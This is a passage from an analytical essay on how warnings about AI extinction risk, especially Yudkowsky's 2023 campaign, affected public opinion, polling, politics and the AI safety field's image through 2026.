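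In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, found a small rise instead. It was not an exact replication, because each participant rated every statement instead of one of each kind. The drop was probably due to chance, but a critic who believes that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms could reasonably ask for another study.

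The researchers do not seem to have wanted to help the people predicting AI doom. When Hoes announced the result, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The phrase annoyed a commentator in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, who otherwise welcomed the finding. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

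Reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than following months of news coverage or listening to Yudkowsky for three hours. More importantly, the experiments tested the worries of individuals, whereas much of the complaint from AI ethics researchers concerns institutions. A newspaper has only one front page, and a regulator who spends a month on runaway AI has one less month to spend on hiring software, even if the public cares about both. The ethics researchers pointed to how governments had framed their response to AI in 2023, and to where funders and students were going. People in AI safety dispute that their field has the larger share of the resources, and a survey of headline readers cannot show who is right.

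## Did the message change what the public believed?

The distraction experiments used headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten, so they don't show how Yudkowsky's own words affected readers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to make the public aware of extinction risk, had studied this ten months earlier, in April 2023, within weeks of the TIME article. It paid Americans to read the article and asked them the same questions before and after. They were noticeably more worried afterward. It is harder to tell whether the wider public also became more worried, because the main national polls hardly moved over the next three years.

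### What the TIME article did to its readers

The Observatory recruited 350 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in surveys. It chose seven news items about extinction from AI and showed each one to a separate group of 50. Before and after seeing their item, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as raised if AI joined their list or moved up it.

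| News item | Share whose awareness rose | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy in TIME | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
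| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article came first on one measure, the estimated chance of extinction, and close to the top on the other two. But 48% of 50 people is only 24 people, and the margin of error on such a small group is

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 34% to 62%. The Economist's lead over TIME amounts to two readers. Even the 18-point gap between Yudkowsky's article and the Fox News items falls just inside the margin for a difference between two groups of this size, which is about 19 points.

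The 11-point average needs the same caution. A group of 50 gains 11 points on average if half of its members each go up by 22 points, but also if six people go from 5% to 97% and nobody else changes. The median rose in every group, so a few people's large changes cannot explain the whole increase. But the Observatory suspected that a few very large changes had raised the averages for CNN and Fox News, where the medians rose less.

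The Observatory's study also had no control group. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an alarming article, all in one sitting, and many could probably guess how the researchers expected their answers to change. A group that read about something else would have shown how much of the change came from this procedure rather than the article. The later headline experiments had a control group, and in them the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about 7% of the scale. Yudkowsky's readers raised their concern by 13% of the scale in their study. The two results are compatible, since a whole article ought to do more than a few headlines, but the Observatory's effect would probably have been smaller in a controlled test.

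Nobody followed up with the participants, which the Observatory listed as a limitation of the study, along with its reliance on self-reported answers. Yudkowsky's readers might have kept their new estimates for years or for only a few days.

The Observatory also wanted such warnings to work, and its founder, Otto Barten, had written one of the seven items with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. This could have biased the test, but Barten's article tied with a Fox News piece for the smallest rise in the estimated chance of extinction.

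Yudkowsky's article raised the estimated chance by 11 points and Barten's by 4, though both appeared in TIME and both raised concern by 1.3. The Observatory thought that trusted outlets had more effect, since more than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME, against 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. That cannot explain a difference between two articles in the same magazine. With groups of 50 the difference may be luck, but if it is real, Yudkowsky's forecast led readers to give a higher number without worrying them more than Barten's article did.

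On average, his readers in the test moved toward his view, so these results contain no sign of the backlash that his allies feared his certainty would cause. But these readers were paid to read to the end. An ordinary reader could give up at the prediction that everyone will die, or never click on the article, and the test did not include such people.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The first question, which participants answered before they read anything, has turned out to be more valuable than the experiment. The Observatory has kept asking it, and the answers measure unprompted awareness, the share of people who name AI as a possible cause of human extinction without being led to it. Answers such as "robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. Otto Barten reported the results of four surveys, each of about 300 Americans:

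- 7% in December 2022
- 12% in April 2023
- 15% in April 2024
- 24% in the latest survey, which took place no later than early February 2026

The Observatory's write-up of the April 2023 test overstated the first of these increases. It described a rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as a growth of 178 percent, but the second figure is 178% of the first, so the growth was 78%. About five more people in every hundred thought of AI.

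The overall rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be sampling error. With 300 people in each survey, the rise from 7% to 12% only just exceeds the margin of error, the rise from 12% to 15% is well within it, and the rise from 15% to 24% is clearly outside it. Barten called the method rough. Some participants did not take the questions seriously, and others contradicted themselves. He thought the 24% figure meant little on its own but that the upward trend was solid.

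The 24% may be too high for the country as a whole. YouGov (2025), a polling company, showed 1,128 Americans a list of possible causes of human extinction that August and let them pick up to three. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, and robots or AI 16%. Picking an item from a list should be easier than thinking of it unaided, so the Observatory's participants probably think about AI more than most Americans do. YouGov weights its sample to match the adult population, while the Observatory only required participants to be adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English. If people who do paid online surveys have also taken up AI faster than others, the trend on Prolific may be steeper than the national one.

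The timing of the rise in awareness makes it hard to credit the 2023 campaign. Of the 17 points gained since December 2022, five came by April 2023 and nine came after April 2024. In the year between, awareness rose by only three points, which could be noise, even though that year included the TED talk, most of Yudkowsky's other appearances, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

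### What national polls found

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys capture a single moment. Two American series do repeat questions about AI from 2023 to 2026, but neither resembles the Observatory's.

Of the two polling series, YouGov's is closer to Yudkowsky's subject. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 45% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives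 the full series of results.

| Year | Named AI unprompted (Observatory) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% |
| 2022 | 7% (December) | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 12% (April) | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 52% |
| 2024 | 15% (April) | 36% (November–December) | 51% |
| 2025 | – | – | 50% |
| 2026 | 24% (by early February) | 45% (March–April) | 52% |

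YouGov's figure for spring 2026 is within the margin of error of its figure for spring 2023. The share who were *very* concerned was 19% in the first poll and 18% in the last. Pew recorded a jump of 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and no large change since. That jump fits the timing of the campaign, but Pew asked about everyday uses of AI, and the worry seems to be largely about work. By 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

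These results can all be right because the questions measure different things. YouGov asks people how they feel about the possibility of extinction, while the Observatory asks what could end humanity and sees whether they mention AI. Someone who saw *The Terminator* decades ago may always have expressed concern when asked YouGov's question, but only recently begun to think of AI when asked the Observatory's. On this reading, the past few years made existing unease about AI easier to call to mind without making many more people uneasy.

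YouGov's question is also ambiguous. When the April 2023 result came out, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread called *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, argued that the wording probably distorted the answers. Respondents could take it to mean either how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think extinction would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned". So not all of the 45% expect AI to kill everyone, and even fewer believe that doom is nearly certain.

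Questions about likelihood are not much more helpful. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Since a quarter of respondents gave that answer even about aliens, the 44% figure is weak evidence that Yudkowsky's argument persuaded the public.

Concern seems to have finally risen in the second half of 2026. In September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 38% of all respondents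 were very concerned. "Could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "cause the end of", so the 73% is not directly comparable with YouGov's 45%.

YouGov's figures suggest that opinion did change, but mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The allies who feared polarization in 2023 were right that opinion could split, and it has now split along political lines. This happened because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives turned against the warning. Yudkowsky's manner on stage is an unlikely cause, since the two groups were about level in the year when he was most visible.

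### Why the credit cannot go to Yudkowsky alone

The jump in unprompted awareness between December 2022 and April 2023 coincided with the TIME article, but also with the arrival of ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842.

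The researchers then used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning. The share of the language made up of warnings tripled. The proportion of articles containing language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because coverage also grew, the number of such articles on the 18 sites rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

Two people also read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One said it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other said 31% and 67.5%. Much of the new worry was about fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, which had nothing to do with Yudkowsky. But the share of sentences about broad, unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, and he was one of the people making such threats sound credible.

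Ryazanov and his colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Their data run to 31 May 2023, so the later months include the pause letter, the TIME article and Hinton's warnings. The data do show how much else Americans were reading. The Observatory itself thought coverage of ChatGPT might explain the rise it had measured, and at least 80% of the participants in each of its April groups had heard of the chatbot.

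By a rough calculation, the article could have raised public awareness only a little by itself. If it raised the awareness of 48% of its readers, as in the test, and the effect lasted, then about 10% of the roughly 260 million American adults (0.05 ÷ 0.48), or some 27 million people, would have had to read it to raise unprompted awareness by five points. The true number would be higher, because the 48% includes people who already had AI on their list and merely moved it up. The article was very popular by the magazine's standards, but nobody has suggested that it had anything like 27 million readers. In the same test, coverage by The Economist, CNN and CNBC, none of it by Yudkowsky, raised awareness about as much.

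Yudkowsky may have had a larger effect indirectly, by making the subject respectable enough for others to raise, or by prompting questions like the one at the White House. This is plausible but almost impossible to measure. To separate the TIME article's effect from that of other events that spring, a pollster would have had to ask the same question every week from January. YouGov first asked its question five days after the article appeared, so its first figure already includes any effect the article had on public opinion in those five days.

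Internet search records are the closest substitute. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, examined Google searches for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025. Search interest was very low throughout and peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement. If the TIME article prompted searches, there were fewer of them than after the statement came out.

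The increase in 2026 is no easier to attribute. The Quinnipiac pollsters introduced their results by citing recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and The Express Tribune linked its poll to warnings from people in the industry. MIRI had been predicting something like the rogue agents and hoping for the industry warnings. But the public was reacting to events and to insiders, and would probably have done so even if Yudkowsky had never given an interview.

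### Persuading an audience in person

MIRI's later outreach has produced better evidence on whether the argument itself persuades people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35, and then took audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

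The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The answers are conditional estimates, not forecasts. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because the median could only change in steps from one range to another. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

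The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most. Nine raised theirs and nobody lowered theirs, for an average gain of 12 points. This is close to the 11 points the Observatory recorded among readers of the TIME article. People who knew a great deal gained three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

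The study shares the Observatory's main weaknesses. It had no control group and no later follow-up, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll from July 2023. The result suggests that an hour of argument can shift the views of people curious enough to attend, but that most of them still stop short of near-certainty.

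### Believing it and doing something about it

Politicians respond to what voters care about, and a voter may believe in a danger without caring much about it. Lakshya Jain surveyed 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

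A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4% of voters out of 73%). Rounding makes both shares uncertain, but they are close. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters cared about it as an issue.

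One explanation is that many of these people don't believe it the way Yudkowsky does, and were only giving a pollster an answer. Others may think extinction is centuries away, or that no vote could prevent it. In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar observation about climate change, noting that more than half of young people in one survey had said humanity was doomed, yet green parties in Europe had not surged.

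Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages might move people from concern to action. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and extinction last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

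The researchers concluded that extinction does not engage the public as a theme. Their data support a narrower claim, because the method measures only which messages people prefer to others. If all 18 messages made people want to sign a petition, one would still rank last. The researchers acknowledged that three sentences cannot represent every way of talking about extinction. They attributed the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of the danger, but admitted that nobody had tested those explanations for AI. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to reach the public through everyday concerns about AI.

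The researchers' advice still deserves attention because they take extinction risk seriously and want policies that would reduce it. They argue that anger about jobs and about chatbots that harm children could win independent audits, safety tests and legal liability, which would also help against worse dangers. MIRI thinks such laws are too weak. Jobs, the winning theme, may also be hard to turn into political pressure, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but mostly thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw their own job as a political matter.

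The Harvard survey and the message test do not conflict. Soares asked people who had chosen to attend his hour-long talk how likely they thought the danger was. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages of a sentence or two on people who had not sought them out, to find which would make them act. Someone could leave the Harvard talk putting the danger at 70% and still find a message about children a better reason to write to Congress. Neither study tracked whether people later wrote letters, donated or voted.

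The results cast doubt on the assumption that people who accept the argument will demand a ban. Only 30% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents were more afraid of people using AI to do harm (52%) than of autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%). That is closer to the view of many of Yudkowsky's critics than to his own.

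## How the exposure changed the image of the AI safety field

Many people in the AI safety field would be content with what those polls favoured, slower development without an outright ban. But Yudkowsky, the person the public saw most of in 2023, thought doom was nearly certain, and his odds were unusual even among people who worry about AI for a living. The mean among 44 AI safety researchers in 2021 was 30%, which is frightening but means humanity will probably survive. In March 2024 Sean Thomas printed a list of well-known people's p(doom) figures in *The Spectator*. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, thought an asteroid was more likely to wipe out humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander gave 33%, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80%, and Yudkowsky gave more than 99%.

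The figures on such lists also measure the risk of different outcomes. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, the researcher Yudkowsky had recommended to Bankless listeners as his main opponent, published a breakdown of his estimates. He saw about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that most people would die. A week later a headline in The Independent read "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Christiano had left OpenAI well before it released ChatGPT, and more than half of the 50% covered outcomes other than most people dying.

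### How "p(doom)" and "doomer" spread

The expression "p(doom)", meaning the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, seems to have first appeared in a LessWrong comment in 2009. In July 2023, Eisikovits (2023) told general readers in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that executives and AI safety researchers had been offering such predictions for months. *The New York Times* published an article about the term that December.

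In the 2010s, internet users applied "doomer" to people who had given up hope over overpopulation or the end of cheap oil. Effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that wants technology to advance without restriction, later used it and "decel", short for "decelerationist", against people who worried about AI. Unlike p(doom), which can be any number from 0 to 100, the "doomer" label is all-or-nothing, so it groups Christiano with Yudkowsky although they had spent years disagreeing.

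The press attention also had mixed effects on Yudkowsky's image. TIME put him on its list of influential people in AI but introduced him there as a "controversial AI theorist". These examples cannot show how common either word became, and Ryazanov and colleagues' count of news articles stops at the end of May 2023, too early to measure this.

### The OpenAI crisis as a war between two camps

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying, without giving details, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helfrich recounts in *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'* that more than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take Altman back.

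Many reporters explained Sam Altman's firing as a clash between AI "doomers" and their opponents, though they did not know its cause. Within a day, Fortune (2023) described a leading early theory about tensions over OpenAI's nonprofit origins, and linked it to a split in the industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers". The next day it described Elon Musk as the surprising leader of the doomers. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) described "a deep cultural rift" but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the full story. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* also said the reasons were unclear. It called the two sides "doomers" and "boomers", terms that Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* soon explained to readers in South Korea. The Free Press called the affair a fight over the soul of Silicon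 Valley. It cast effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the AI safety field, as the side that sees AI as a threat to humankind.

The people involved did not fit these roles well. Altman had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, while Musk had started an AI company that year. Columbia Journalism Review described other theories circulating at the time, including a rumoured technical advance and a quarrel among board members centred on Helen Toner, a policy researcher associated with effective altruism.

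Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, wrote publicly that the dispute was not about any specific disagreement on safety, although his p(doom) of between 5% and 50% had seemed to support the two-camps story. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of an outside law firm, which attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, and Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety may therefore have mattered mainly as one of the subjects on which the board thought it could not rely on Altman.

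These accounts could all be true even if no one on the board believed in near-certain doom. Still, many readers must have first heard of the AI safety field that week, as the losing side in a boardroom coup that about 90% of the staff opposed. That probably hurt the field's reputation more than anything Yudkowsky said on a podcast.

### Many views, one line of argument

Bristow and colleagues wrote about the division between AI ethics researchers and the AI safety field, but their objections also apply to dividing people into doomers and accelerationists. People disagree about how soon AI will do most paid work, whether anyone should be able to download powerful models, and whether AI companies' concentration of power is undemocratic. A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. Someone can want strict regulation while dismissing the risk of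 extinction, and people who do fear extinction may distrust every available regulator.

Bristow and colleagues worry that when people sort themselves into camps, the debate loses its "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side on one point and so help their own side understand it. They also object to using "safety" to refer only to extinction, because this implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it misjudges.

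Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, raised a similar complaint two weeks after the British government held its first AI Safety Summit. People had already lost state benefits because of faulty systems, and refugees had been denied asylum because of bad translations, so safety looked like an aim nobody could oppose, but she argued that the summit's conception of it was different. The complaint becomes stronger as more people associate "AI safety" with extinction, and Yudkowsky's prominence can only have strengthened that association.

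Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, offer a reason why it was so easy to describe the field as two camps. They used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who engaged with the moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, but seldom both. One man said he tuned out completely whenever he heard "catastrophic" or another big-sounding word. He is only one person, but his reaction is the kind Yudkowsky's allies worried about. People may hold many different views, as Bristow and colleagues say, and still argue as if there were only two sides.

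Anthis and colleagues also describe how a warning can backfire. Investors may hear only the first half of "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation". Their example is Yudkowsky. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's remark is poor evidence about the 2023 campaign. He made it before the Bankless interview came out, so it concerns what Yudkowsky had written for insiders years earlier, and he had reason to enjoy saying it about a man who wanted his company closed. But it suggests that MIRI's old fear of exciting the wrong people had some basis. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot support strong causal claims.

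### Schumer's question and the answers

In March 2023, reporters and the press secretary laughed when Peter Doocy asked about extinction at the White House. On 6 December, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked seventeen invited experts for their odds of extinction. His opening remarks (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023) mention the letter that called for a six-month pause, but not the TIME article. He told the participants that the aim was not to cause panic, and asked them to find something better than the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power.

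A participant told Axios that the p(doom) answers were "all over the place" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023), and some people declined to give one. Schumer would not tell the reporters his own number. Miller (2023) spoke to several attendees for *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, and some found it "surreal" or "mind boggling" to discuss p(doom) in the Senate at all.

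Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was encouraged that the conversation was happening. He put the odds somewhere in the double digits and told Miller that he did not think much about the exact number. He said the odds were unacceptable whether they matched a coin toss (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or a round of Russian roulette (about 17%). The case he made to senators therefore held even at one chance in six. Yudkowsky had given TIME a figure of 99% that same year, and five months after Bourgon spoke, MIRI argued in its communications strategy that officials had to understand that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

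Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question about p(doom). He said the danger was a decision problem because, unlike the weather, it depended on people's choices. He also said that several participants put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Nobody has published the full set of answers, so this observation rests on his recollection.

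Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, had no such stake and was still sceptical. She told Miller that she grouped AGI with other hypothetical risks, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. In her written *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she advised policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims. Okezue Bell, the president of a technology advocacy group, told Miller that many in the room thought tackling present harms such as discrimination would help prevent the larger ones.

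Some participants also suggested that the alarm might be a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Others told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea.

Schumer came away thinking that some of the people he had expected to be most worried were calmer than he had supposed. Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped organize the forum, told reporters that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday" and "not doomsday", but that "there are many gradations in between", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. The senators promised committee work on five or six bills but would not name any. The forum is evidence that the AI safety field's vocabulary had reached the top of American politics, but not that the case for near-certain doom had, since hardly anyone in the room seems to have made that case.

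### New campaigners and recruits

PauseAI is the clearest case of new recruits. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded it in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. Its members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month and outside the British summit in November. In May 2024 they held protests in thirteen countries. PauseAI wants to halt training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This position is much closer to Yudkowsky's demand than to the six-month letter.

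The timing suggests that the publicity that spring helped. But Meindertsma traces his own worry to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so even here Yudkowsky's interviews may only have made other people ready to join.

There is even less evidence on how the campaign affected careers. The admirer who criticized the TED talk credited Yudkowsky with bringing them into the field, and others on LessWrong tell similar stories, but they are a self-selected group and many had read him long before 2023. A useful survey would ask people who started working on AI safety after 2022 what drew them in, with ChatGPT, Hinton and Yudkowsky as separate answers. It would also need to reach people who considered the field but were put off, because surveys of current members miss them. Without such a survey, anyone claiming that the campaign brought many people into the field, or drove them away, is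 guessing.

### The book's reception

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and reached *The New York Times* bestseller list. This is weak evidence of a broad readership, because the list omits sales figures and advance orders from loyal followers can raise a book's ranking in its first week. The endorsements are better evidence of the argument's standing. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and security expert Bruce Schneier recommended the book, while the TIME article had no backers of that kind.

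The title also restored the condition that Doocy had dropped at the White House, that everyone dies only if somebody builds superhuman AI. Reviewers were divided. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* ran under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which revived the charge that such warnings serve the industry. Other critics disliked the parables, as Barnett and his co-writers did. The *Times* profile of Yudkowsky that month was at least as much about him as about his argument, and its headline called him a prophet of doom. After two and a half years of exposure, journalists took the subject more seriously, but many were still more interested in Yudkowsky himself.

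### The calls to slow down in 2026

P(doom) reached its largest audience in September 2026 through Jacob Coxon's resignation post, rather than through Yudkowsky. The post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger, Coxon's former colleague at Anthropic, backed him, put P(doom) at more than 10%, and added that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

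Axios offered a good explanation of the panic that followed. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for being very unsure, but to outsiders it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes will end in catastrophe. The figure was about a tenth of Yudkowsky's, but it was alarming enough coming from someone who worked on the machines. In the same week Christiano, whom many newspapers would have called a "doomer" two years earlier, joined OpenAI's board and warned that if people built a superintelligence without better alignment, they would probably lose control of it for good, and most of them could die.

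Two months before that, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who had taken part in Schumer's forum. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that work. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) misreported this as a request to slow down, which the signatories had not yet made.

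Anthropic's chief executive went further. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, though he expected progress to still seem fast. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This objection to p(doom) itself is close to Russell's answer to Schumer.

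The demands of 2023 and 2026 share a vocabulary, but they would have very different effects.

| Demand | What would stop or slow | For how long | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months | The laboratories |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs, worldwide | Indefinitely | Governments, with airstrikes as a last resort |
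| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated | The US government, with other countries, would develop the means |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training runs that a government judges too risky, and the use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before such use | Companies and governments, under new laws |

Amodei opposes a general pause. He and Yudkowsky agree that losing control of AI is a real danger, but Amodei thinks careful companies can reduce it while they keep building, whereas Yudkowsky thinks this approach would kill everyone.

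The people who made the calls of 2026 gave reasons other than the campaign of 2023. The staff cited the automation of research, and Amodei cited how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, when Yudkowsky was still writing mostly for insiders. Some signatories may have first taken the danger seriously after hearing Yudkowsky, but nobody has asked them.

The insults directed at the field have also changed. Amodei wrote that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because of its warnings. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the November proposals as regulatory capture, according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026). Schumer's guests had dismissed that suspicion in 2023, but it is now the standard reply.

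Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and was willing to believe the concern was genuine. But he asked why the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Slowing the race may benefit whichever company is ahead. That objection would not have applied to Yudkowsky's plan, which would have required Anthropic to switch off its largest clusters.
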